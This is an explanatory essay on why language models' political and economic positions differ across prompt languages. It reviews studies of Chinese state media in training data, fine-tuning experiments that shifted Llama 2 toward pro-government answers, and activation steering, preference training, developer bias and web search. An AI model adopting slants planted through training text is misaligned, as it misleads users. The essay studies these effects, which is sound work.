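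The study scored each document from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences it shared with an article in either collection, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. To check this cutoff, two research assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86 percent of the pairs, one document had copied from the other or both had copied from a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 percent.

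About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. It was highest for documents that mention plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the researchers' companion website. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

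The researchers chart the match rate for one keyword, the economy, without giving the exact figure. It lies within the same range, so documents about the economy matched at least twice as often as documents in general. They counted a document as about the economy if it contained the Chinese word for "economy" and the word for either "society" or "development". Officials often use those words together, as in "economic and social development", so the search may have picked out more official prose than a search for "wages" or "prices" would have.

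The documents that matched state media outnumber pages from the Chinese Wikipedia's website by 41 to 1. That comparison is not quite fair, because it counts state media's phrasing wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way, 0.13 percent of the documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1.

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked every government website would still keep most of them. The ten websites with the most matches include a biotechnology company's, a machinery manufacturer's and one for reading novels. Most of the documents share passages with state media but are not full reprints, so removing duplicate pages would leave many of them in place. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments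 May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the same phrasing recirculates until it "looks like part of the broader information environment".

### From the corpus into the model

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models themselves. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave the first ten words of each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models. They counted a phrase as memorized if changing less than 40 percent of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one. By this measure, the models had memorized between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases.

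For comparison, the researchers used phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. Several of the ones that models completed were standard notices that appear on huge numbers of pages, such as a website's statement that it does not endorse the articles it reprints. The models completed the state phrases at least as often.

The models had therefore probably seen this material in training, but a model can complete a slogan without agreeing with it. One of the completed phrases comes close to economics, since it recommends a path to modernization for developing countries that want faster growth and continued independence. A model could use that phrase to defend China's development policy or to explain what the government says about it.

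To find out whether such text can change a model's answers, the researchers gave the open model Llama 2 additional training. They used the version with 13 billion parameters, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
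- ordinary web pages of similar length from CulturaX

Researchers saved each copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, then used the same English examples to train every saved version to answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare these versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had been further trained only on the English examples.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer about the Chinese government in almost 80 percent of the comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but less so, and ordinary web pages had the smallest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes, but the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that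 China was a democracy.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the content of the text matters, because the researchers controlled what text each copy was trained on. If training on Chinese were the only cause, all three kinds of text should have had the same effect. The comparison with other state-controlled news also makes it unlikely that subject matter explains the result.

It is harder to say how large the effect would be in commercial models. The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The model was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, and text used late in training tends to influence a model more. In CulturaX, 6,400 documents would be about one in 30,000 of those in Chinese, scattered among the rest. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but say they do not know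 how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train their models.

The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. These languages share some written characters with simplified Chinese, so the model breaks their text into some of the same fragments. English answers changed too, though less than Chinese ones. Because of this spillover, the difference between languages would be smaller than the text's total effect.

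### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

If commercial models learned from the same material, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and had nine research assistants compare the answers. The researchers translated each pair of answers into a single language to hide which prompt had been in Chinese. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, when it was not.

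The researchers then had a model judge answers to a similar set of questions. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The effect was no smaller in the more capable models. Chinese prompts also made several of the models more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not clearly more favourable to the United States or Britain.

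These questions had little to do with economic policy, such as whether a leader did more good than harm or whether a country's courts were fair. The closest to economics were about central banks, such as whether China's is trustworthy or serves the people's interests, but someone can trust a central bank and still think its interest rate is too high.

The same pattern appeared with real people's questions, which the researchers took from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer websites. Some people in the ChatGPT collection asked about economics, including whether there would be a financial crisis in 2024 and how trade friction with the US would affect China's high-tech industry. The test left out questions like these because it used only questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

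### Media freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers. Most text about national politics in such a language probably comes from that country's media. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the two Claude models about each country's government, leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. They then compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

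The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. The pattern did not appear in answers to questions about the United States in the same languages, so these languages do not simply produce more positive answers about every country.

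This result is a correlation, and the researchers present it as one. A shortage of text is not a good explanation, because Estonian is also a small language and Estonia has some of the freest media in the world. A harder problem is that each score compares answers in the local language with answers in English. Foreign journalists may write more critically about repressive governments, which would make the English answers less favourable even if the local text had no effect. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. That rules out a cause peculiar to English, but text about a repressive government may be more critical in most foreign languages.

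The companies had essentially retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests on newer models, and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. Messing (2026), a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability in the national language relative to English, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The ranking of countries by press freedom therefore predicts the pattern very well, but the correlation does not measure how large the differences between the answers are.

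Two years later, every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases than the older ones.

The new tests also show that a model's answers depend on more than the text in the prompt language. In a comparison of nine models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Messing found what looked like state media talking points in its English answers. Switching from Chinese to English would remove less of the slant with DeepSeek than with a model that favours China mainly in Chinese.

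### What this can explain about economic positions

State-coordinated media can teach a model an economic position only if the government has one and its media repeat it. That is the case for US tariffs and China's self-reliance in technology. Guey and colleagues found a clear shift in Mandarin on US tariffs, and among economic issues, Lim and Röttger found the largest difference between English and Chinese texts on technological self-reliance. State media may say much less about rent control or a robot tax, in which case this mechanism would predict little or no shift.

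It also does not predict a general shift to the left or the right. A government that protects its industries would push answers in its language towards protectionism, and one that depends on exports might push them towards free trade. A left-right score averaged over many languages could hide both effects.

Government control of the text is also a poor explanation for the differences between English, Spanish and French on the Political Compass. Each of these languages has many speakers in several countries, so no single government controls most of the text, and none of the three is among the 37 national languages. Italian is one of the 37, and Italy belongs to a group of countries with fairly free media, where the answers in the two languages differed little. If the text explains why GPT-5.2 moved left in French, that text is probably ordinary journalism and commentary.

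Waight and colleagues found signs that institutions other than state media can have a similar influence. They asked models about childhood vaccination, for which countries' health authorities publish different schedules. The results suggested that the answers depend on what those authorities publish and on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. Vaccine schedules are simpler than economic arguments, because each country has one official schedule, while its people hold many opinions about taxes.

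### The same column in many languages

Some economic commentary appears in many languages. Project Syndicate, for instance, translates columns by economists and politicians and distributes them to newspapers around the world. Readers in Jakarta and Madrid may see the same American professor's argument against tariffs, each in their own language.

Translated columns give many languages the same arguments, which should make a model's answers more similar across languages. State-coordinated text makes them differ more, because it gives one language arguments that are rare in others. The size of either effect depends on how much other text each language has.

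In an invented example, a syndicate translates 2,000 columns on trade into two languages. One has a million documents on trade in total and the other ten thousand. Among the columns, 10 percent favour tariffs. Among all the other documents, 60 percent do, in both languages. If w is the columns' share of the documents on trade, then:

share in favour of tariffs = (1 − w) × share among other documents + w × share among columns

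| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on trade | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Translated columns | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Columns as a share of documents (w) | 0.2% | 20% |
| In favour of tariffs, other documents | 60% | 60% |
| In favour of tariffs, all documents | 59.9% | 50% |

The same 2,000 columns lower support for tariffs by ten percentage points in the language with less text but hardly change it in the language with more. This creates a gap between the two languages even though their local writers agree.

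With other starting figures, the columns would narrow the gap between the two languages. Suppose that only 30 percent of the other documents in the large language favour tariffs, perhaps because many of the columnists come from countries where people speak it. Adding the columns would leave the large language at about 30 percent but lower the small one from 60 percent to 50, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to 20. Two small languages would also move closer together if each received the same columns. If the columns made up 20 percent of the documents in both, a gap of 30 points would shrink to 24.

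Removing duplicates would not prevent this. If ten newspapers print the same Thai translation, a developer may keep only one copy, but the Thai and Indonesian versions have different words, so both stay in the corpus.

These figures describe the text, not the model's answers, because a model does not simply give each answer in proportion to the documents that support it. They also exclude what the model learns from English text, which may include millions of documents on trade. Columns translated from English may therefore add little to what the model would learn from the originals.

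Machine translation extends the same mechanism to almost any page. A company or campaign group can publish its English website in 30 languages at little cost, and in the smaller languages these pages may outnumber articles by local economists. Unlike syndicated columns, they often give no sign of being translations, so their share of a corpus is hard to measure. Machine translation can also introduce errors. "Liberal" often means left of centre in American English but in favour of free markets in much of Europe, so a literal translation of an American article about liberal economic policy could make arguments about left-of-centre policy read as arguments about free-market policy.

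### How to test the effect of translated columns

The effect of translated columns remains a hypothesis, because neither Waight and colleagues nor the studies that compare models' positions across languages measured it. There are reasons to expect the effect to be weaker than that of state media. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution has the most influence if it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and publishes in a language that has little training text and is spoken mainly in one country. Translated columns in a small language meet the last condition. But a syndicate produces far less text than a national propaganda department, and its columnists choose their own words and often disagree with each other.

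A researcher could begin by counting translated columns. The five-word matching that found Chinese state media in CulturaX would work equally well with a syndicate's archive in each language. The counts would replace the invented 0.2 and 20 percent with real figures, at least for columns that newspapers leave free to read. If translated columns made up only one in a million documents on trade, even in small languages, there would be little reason to investigate further.

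If the share were larger, an experiment could follow the design that Waight and colleagues used with Llama 2. The researcher would take an open model that has seen little text in, say, Indonesian, and give separate copies additional training on different sets of Indonesian documents:

- translated columns that oppose tariffs
- translated columns that support tariffs, matched by length, date and country discussed
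- columns by Indonesian writers, half on each side
- ordinary Indonesian web pages

All the copies would then receive the same post-training and answer the same questions about tariffs in Indonesian, English and a third language. The questions would include reversed statements to detect a tendency to agree regardless of content. Raters would score the longer responses without knowing which copy wrote them.

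If the two sets of translated columns moved the Indonesian answers in opposite directions, their arguments would have to be the cause, since both copies of the model would have been trained on the same amount of Indonesian text. If both sets moved the answers in the same direction, the cause would more likely be the style of translated newspaper prose or greater fluency in Indonesian. The English answers would show how much of any change was limited to Indonesian.

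The experiment would also need to vary the proportion of columns in the training text, for example 0.2, 2 and 20 percent, with the rest ordinary text. The researcher could spread the columns throughout training so that they don't all come last. To test whether translation matters, the researcher could train another copy of the model on the same columns in the original English. If its Indonesian answers changed just as much, translating the columns would have made no difference.

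### Does the text reflect what people think?

Differences between languages might arise without any government or syndicate influencing the text. If people in one country want higher taxes on the rich, more of them will write in favour of such taxes, and a model that learns from their writing may lean the same way.

The available evidence does little to support this explanation. Besides the failed match with the World Values Survey, *Clash of Languages* reports that the models' neutral points fit a division of the world into civilizations no better than chance. The researchers expected language to matter more on topics that involve deeply held values, such as religion, than on technical ones, such as public transport. Language explained an average of 8.1 percent of the variation on the value-based topics and 7.1 percent on the technical ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.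 In Barmettler's Swiss test, the models also did not reproduce the gaps between French-speaking and German-speaking voters.

But the mismatch with the survey is weak evidence against the public opinion explanation, because each neutral point is relative to the model's own arguments in that language. If public opinion in a country moved all the text in its language towards stricter regulation, the arguments on both sides could move too, and the neutral point might not change. The survey also samples people by country, while text in a language such as Spanish or Arabic comes from many countries with different opinions.

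In the Llama 2 experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages, which are closer to what the public writes, led to answers less favourable to the government than scripted news did. This suggests that official text has an influence beyond any opinions it shares with the public. The experiment does not completely separate the influence of official text from that of public opinion, because censorship affects what ordinary people publish, and years of state media may have changed what they think.

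Economic policy could offer a cleaner test, because public opinion and published commentary sometimes disagree. Suppose polls in a country show a clear majority for tariffs, while most of the freely available articles in its language, many of them translated columns, argue against them. A model that opposed tariffs more in that language than in others would be following the articles rather than the public. If it supported them more, the polls would better predict the model's position, and researchers would have to look for the cause in less formal writing, such as forum posts and readers' comments.

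## How later training and web search carry views between languages

A model uses the same parameters for every language, so training in one language can change its answers in another. This should make its positions more alike across languages, although post-training and web search can also create new differences.

### Shared concepts and separate habits

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the activations for the same sentence in several languages to see where the model treats them alike. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a common account in which the model first converts the input language into concepts that its languages share, then works with those concepts, and then converts the result into the output language. Some of the evidence comes from experiments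 in which researchers copy the activations for a concept from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another and check whether the output changes to match.

On this account, "minimum wage" and "Mindestlohn" produce much the same activations in the middle of the model. Patterns in German text can still affect the last stage, when the model selects German words and tends to use phrases that often occur together in that text.

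A model's middle layers also retain information about the language of the text. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found that two dimensions contained 98 percent of the variation in one layer of a Qwen model, but most of the information about the language was in the other dimensions. Later layers could use this information to make different arguments more likely in different languages.

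Researchers disagree about how much of the shared stage is English. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues converted Llama 2's intermediate activations into words and argued that the model routed other languages through English-like representations. Later studies, which Holmström and colleagues review, found that this apparent reliance on English depends on the mix of languages in the training data, and that the representations often combine several languages. A shared stage can also develop without any English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its languages overlapped most in the same middle layers as in a model also trained on English.

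Sharing between languages is hard to measure. Holmström and colleagues applied four measures to 21 models and got conflicting results. On one measure, XGLM, which was trained on 30 languages, and OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English, both scored 0.03. But when the researchers trained both models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM scored 0.55 and OPT 0.41. A measure based on whether a word's nearest neighbours include words from other languages predicted these task scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90.

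None of this shows that a model shares opinions across languages, because the tasks, such as reading comprehension and sorting texts by topic, have right answers. A model could represent "tariff" identically in English and Mandarin and still be more likely in Mandarin to follow it with a point about disrupted trade. To find out whether positions carry over, researchers have to change a model's positions in one language and measure the effect in others.

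### Training on English preferences alone

Weeber and colleagues used only English text to train left-wing and right-wing versions of both Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the models that had given stable answers in their five-language comparison.

The text came from party manifestos in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. The researchers drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements and put each into a prompt that asked whether the model agreed. They included each prompt with the answer options in both orders, which gave them 20,000 examples. They then applied direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each example and less likely to give the rejected one. For a statement in favour of market regulation, the preferred answer was agreement in the left-wing version and disagreement in the right-wing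 version. Each version had equal numbers of statements to accept and reject, so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

In most policy areas, the positions moved in the intended direction by similar amounts in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The move to the right was larger, which the researchers attribute to the models' left-leaning starting points. The languages differed significantly only in the right-wing Llama's answers on the welfare state.

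The training had a less even effect on how often the models took a clear position. Before it, more than 98 percent of the answers in each language clearly agreed or disagreed, although those averages covered more models. Afterwards, 96.3 percent of the English answers and 86.5 percent of the French ones did. The drop may have been larger in French because the trained models sometimes answered French prompts in English.

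The researchers also had the models write short opinion pieces on subjects such as privatization and corporate taxes. The right-wing versions wrote the least left-leaning texts, but almost all the models still leaned left. Training on agree-or-disagree answers therefore seems to have changed the models' longer writing less than it changed their answers.

If most post-training data are in English, as Weeber and colleagues believe, each new round of training should move a model's positions in all five languages together. Whether this closes an existing gap depends on the training. If a model scores −5 on a left-right scale in English and −7 in French, training that moves both scores two points to the right leaves them at −3 and −5, still two points apart. Training that teaches the model to present both sides of every dispute narrows the gap by pulling both scores towards the same point. The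 experiment could not test this narrowing well, because positions in the five languages hardly differed to begin with.

Views in distant languages are less certain to shift in the same way. Weeber and colleagues expect a language with little training text to follow English, but they leave open what would happen in Chinese or Arabic. They cite an earlier study in which preference training in English also reduced stereotypes and toxic language in other languages, with no consistent difference between Western and non-Western languages. That makes it plausible that views would transfer to distant languages too, though views on economic policy may not follow the same pattern.

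Chinese has a great deal of text, and the commercial chatbots Waight and colleagues tested still favoured China more in Chinese than in English after post-training. Their Llama 2 experiment also suggests that transfer is easier between related scripts. In a language with very little text, the model may not understand the question well enough to apply what it learned in English.

### Steering a model while it answers

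Training changes a model permanently. Steering changes only its activations while it writes an answer. Gurgurov and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B to test whether a political direction found in English also works in other languages. They followed these steps:

1. They gave the model 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text.
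2. They tested how well each head's activations separated the two groups. The best head did so with 90 percent accuracy.
3. For each of the 256 best heads, a quarter of the total, they subtracted the average activations for conservative texts from those for liberal texts and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction, v.
4. While the model answered the Political Compass, they pushed each head's activations along its direction:

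new activations = old activations + α × σ × v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along the direction, and α sets the strength of the push. Reversing the direction pushes the model towards conservative answers.

In English, the answers moved the intended way with all 11 introductions to the statements. The same directions also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, although the researchers had found them using only English texts. The model must therefore represent some of the difference between liberal and conservative writing in the same way across these languages.

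Steering also produced many refusals and irrelevant answers in some languages. These are the average numbers of unusable answers on the 62-statement test, with α set to 25:

| Language | No steering | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

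The liberal result in Turkish is based on fewer than half of the statements. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the languages differ because the model had more training data in some than in others. Slovenian does not fit that explanation well, because steering disrupted the French answers far more, even though Llama 3.1 officially supports French but not Slovenian.

The push was also 25 times the normal spread of the activations. The experiment shows that these directions can control the answers, but not that they cause the ordinary differences between a model's Turkish and English answers.

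### Steering to bring languages together

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used steering to make a model's answers more alike across languages. It tested two open models of about seven billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. The method first rotates each language's activations to line up with those for English, so that the same steering direction can be used for every language. It then pushes the activations towards neutral, and pushes harder when the model is more confident.

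They report average scores on the Political Compass in 32 languages, with the economic and social statements combined. Negative scores are left-wing or libertarian, and positive ones right-wing or authoritarian:

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | +2.62 | +0.90 |
| Thai | +1.36 | +0.46 |
| French | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Chinese | −0.55 | −0.18 |
| German | −0.71 | −0.24 |
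| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |

After steering, the gap between the two extremes, Zulu and Portuguese, fell from 5.11 points to 1.69. But the score in each of the 32 languages shrank to between 31 and 44 percent of its original value. The languages moved closer together because all the scores shrank by similar proportions, and a model that answered everything more mildly would produce the same pattern.

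The Zulu score may not measure ideology very well, either. The score for each statement depends on how firmly the model agrees or disagrees with it, so some of the +2.62 could come from a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. The researchers also warn that using English as the reference could carry an English slant into the other languages.

Steering may be less effective on economics. An earlier study, *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025), reduced its measure of social bias in English by 50 percent, but its best reduction on the economic axis was about 30 percent. It measured bias by counting keywords, with "inequality" and "regulation" counted as left-wing and "growth" and "innovation" as right-wing. "Regulation reduces inequality" and "regulation never reduces inequality" therefore get the same score.

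### The developer's part

Developers may put much more work into some languages than others, but few publish how much. The number of unusable answers is a rough indication of this effort. Gurgurov and colleagues found that, without steering, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.5 unusable answers in English, 27.0 in Spanish and 29.3 in Russian. Qwen 3 models gave almost none in any of the 14 languages. Effort probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the larger Llama 3.1 averaged only 0.2 in Spanish. Someone who asks the smaller model about taxes in Spanish may not get a usable answer.

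Post-training can also add the developer's own leanings. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, before and after post-training. They wrote short accounts of disputes between two countries, including trade coercion and limits on technology exports, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles.

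After post-training, six of the seven models had moved towards the side of their developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. With only seven models, this pattern could be due to chance. The models may also have had preferences before post-training that the multiple-choice questions did not detect.

Mistral, the only French model, favoured France when prompted in French but not in English or Chinese. The comparison with English is shaky because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9 percent in English.

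Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias comes from post-training and not from the pre-training data, but their results on language are more mixed. Before post-training, all seven models were slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Afterwards, five still were, while two were more favourable in English, and the average change in the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the idea that the gap begins with the pre-training text in each language. The translations could also have caused the gap, since the Chinese versions imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

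Buyl and colleagues found signs that a model's developer and the language of the prompt both affect its answers on an economic subject. When describing political figures, models from Russian companies were relatively favourable to those associated with nationalisation, while models from Western companies were relatively critical of them. On average across all the models, prompts in Russian also led to more favourable descriptions of these figures. More generally, the differences between developers' regions resembled those between the regions' main languages, and the differences were larger when region and language changed together. Answers in English, French and Spanish were much alike, which agrees with the results from Weeber and colleagues.

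These comparisons cannot show what the developers intended, since a company also influences a model through its choice of training text. A developer's leaning also does not necessarily make a model's positions differ between languages. If a company makes its model more favourable to free trade by the same amount in every language, the gaps between languages stay the same.

### When the model searches the web

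Suppose someone asks in French about a wealth tax, and the product sends a French query to a search engine. Seven of the ten pages it finds support the tax. When the question is asked in English, three of the ten pages support the tax. If the model summarises each set faithfully, the French answer will be more favourable to the tax, even if the model would give the same answer in both languages without search.

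Naming the country may not solve this. A French query about a French tax will probably return the domestic debate, while an English one may return foreign newspapers and investors' newsletters. Search could also narrow a gap between languages, for example if both queries lead to the same official statistics or if the product translates every query into English.

The language of the retrieved pages might matter as well as their arguments. Bladon and Bent combined a Chinese account of a dispute with an English question. Mistral's answers were almost the same as when both were in Chinese, and very different from when both were in English. For Qwen, the language of the account and the language of the question mattered about equally. Retrieved pages play a similar role in a prompt to those accounts, so an English question that brings up Chinese pages might get an answer closer to the one a Chinese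 question would get. Bladon and Bent did not test this with a search engine.

An audit of search engines and chatbots during the 2024 elections gives some evidence that web search affects what a chatbot emphasises. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) put neutral questions to four search engines and two chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT. Copilot could search the web, but ChatGPT could not in this test. When asked which issues mattered most in the US election, Copilot gave a mix of issues that closely resembled that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. ChatGPT named fewer issues that mattered equally to both parties' voters.

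On Google, 83 percent of the issues mattered more to Republican voters, while Bing's were fairly balanced. A chatbot that relied on Google might therefore have raised different issues from one that relied on Bing, even in the same language. The resemblance to Bing is only suggestive, because the US part of the audit included just 77 chatbot answers, and Copilot and ChatGPT differ in more than their access to the web.

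Damião and colleagues questioned the chatbots only in each European country's main language, so they could not compare a chatbot's answers to the same question in two languages. They also did not compare the sources behind answers in different languages, a comparison that would provide the most direct evidence on economic policy.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern:

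| Cause | Shift between languages | With search turned off | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in each language | Varies by topic, largest where the texts disagree most | Remains | Exists before post-training |
| Uneven post-training | Similar on most topics, often as refusals, caution or agreement | Remains | Appears or changes with post-training |
| Developer's leaning | Small, unless the leaning is stronger in one language | Remains | Differs between companies |
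| Web search | Varies by topic and over time | Disappears | Changes when the pages change |

A model that refuses questions about taxes, tariffs and rent control more often in Spanish probably had less post-training in Spanish. If it differs only on tariffs, the Spanish pretraining text is a more likely cause. If the difference disappears when the user turns off search, it came from the retrieved pages.

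In *Clash of Languages*, most of the effect of language seemed to depend on the topic, and Guey and colleagues found a much bigger shift in Mandarin on tariffs than on chips. Both results fit the influence of text better than a general difference in post-training.

Post-training can still cause a shift on one topic, because a company might train its model to be cautious about tariffs only in English. Comparing the model before and after post-training would help settle this, but outsiders can do this only if the developer releases both versions. A gap can also have several causes. If turning search off halves the gap between French and English answers, the retrieved pages account for about half of it, and the rest must come from the model, the wording of the question or chance.

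## Should a model give the same judgment in every language?

If a model learned about wages from Spanish and English texts that differ, it might give Spanish speakers worse advice, or advice that suits them better. Knowing why its position changes with the language is therefore not enough to tell whether the change is a fault.

### The case for consistency

Whether a minimum wage increase in Spain reduces employment there doesn't depend on the language of the question. A model that gives different forecasts for the same event in different languages is also less accurate than it could be, even if nobody knows which forecast is better.

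Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance in English that a planned increase will reduce employment, but a 40 percent chance in Spanish. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For any two forecasts p and q, and either outcome:

average error of p and q = error of their midpoint + ((p − q) / 2)²

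The last term here is 0.0225. If employment falls, the two forecasts have an average error of 0.225, while answering 55 percent in both languages would give 0.2025. If employment does not fall, the figures are 0.325 and 0.3025. The single forecast has the lower error in both cases. If more people ask in one language than in the other, the same holds for an average of the two forecasts weighted by the number of users in each language.

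That improvement holds only on average. If employment does fall, English speakers would have been better off with the original 70 percent. The argument supports having one forecast per question, but that forecast could still be inaccurate.

The case for equal treatment is strongest when speakers of two languages face the same decision. In a Swiss referendum, German and Romansh speakers vote on the same proposal under the same laws. Yet in Barmettler's test, Mistral Large rejected at least 15 proposals in German that it approved in Romansh. Differences between countries cannot justify that inconsistency. English and Spanish speakers in the United States are in the same position when Congress debates the federal minimum wage.

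Levy Yeyati and colleagues add an argument about accountability. They draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that unhappy customers can put pressure on a company by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). If French speakers never see a model's English answers, they can't leave or complain because the French ones differ. *Clash of Languages* makes the related point that speakers of languages with less training text are the least likely to be able to compare answers across languages.

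Companies may also have less reason to fix such differences. Checking political content in each language costs money, and regulators, public benchmarks and academic audits focus almost entirely on English, so a company weighing cost against benefit will tend to do more of this work in English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not observe what companies spend, so their results neither confirm nor refute this explanation. Mistral is a French company, but its model moved two points on the social axis between English and French. Alibaba's Qwen had no robust shift across English, Spanish and French, none of which is the language of its main market.

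The accountability argument shows that users need to know about differences between languages, but it doesn't show that every difference is wrong. If a company published its model's answers to the same hundred tax questions in 20 languages, users could complain or leave even if the answers still differed. The argument therefore supports audits at least as well as it supports consistency.

### The case against

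Good advice on a policy depends on the country, so a model that recommended the same minimum wage everywhere would give bad advice. A minimum wage of €14 an hour would change little where almost everyone earns more, but it could close businesses where half the workforce earns less.

This is a reason to adapt to the country, though, and not to the language. A judgment can be written as a function:

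judgment = f(evidence, values, country)

Consistency requires only that a model's judgment not depend on the language of the prompt. A model is consistent if it recommends that the United States adopt an increase and that Germany wait, whether the prompt is in English or German.

A more serious worry is that consistency would in practice mean agreement with English, because a developer would probably treat the English answers as the standard and change the others to match. Arguments that economists make mainly in Spanish, such as those about Latin American workers without formal contracts, might then become rarer in Spanish answers without becoming more common in English ones.

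Some evidence suggests that English answers would be a narrow standard. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The people read everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose their favourite of four responses, three of which differed in the values they expressed. Some sets contrasted secular with traditional values, and others self-expression with economic and physical security.

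In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security. Making every language match English would remove some of that variety. However, the study measured broad values and did not cover taxes or trade.

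A developer could make a model's answers consistent by drawing on evidence in every language, so that a Spanish study of informal work also changes the English answer. This would be better than copying the English answers into other languages, but it would take more work.

Models can also be consistently wrong. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each divided a national social budget six times for Spain and six times for Germany. On average, they gave pensions 15.3 percent in Spain and 14.1 percent in Germany, while pensions actually take up about 40 to 45 percent of social spending in Europe. They gave housing about four times its actual share.

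A Spanish government that adopted the models' average budget would have to cut pensions by almost two-thirds, though what governments spend is not necessarily what they should spend. The researchers suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, more than where the money goes. The format of the task may also have contributed, because the models had to divide the budget among 72 categories, only five of them about pensions. An equal split would have given pensions 6.9 percent, close to GPT-4o's 7.9 percent for Spain. The study did not vary the prompt language, but a model that made the same mistake in Spanish and German would still pass a test of consistency across languages.

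Forcing answers to agree could also hide the influence of the training text. Waight and colleagues found signs of state media's influence partly by comparing answers in Chinese and English. If a developer trained a model until its answers matched, that comparison would find no difference, but the same articles would still be in the training text and might affect answers in both languages. A small gap between languages is therefore reassuring only if someone has also checked the answers against the evidence.

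### Is language a guide to a user's country or values?

Someone could defend a model that changes its judgment between languages by saying that it adapts its answers to its readers. This defense would hold only if a user's language indicated where they live or what they value, and if the model's answers shifted to match.

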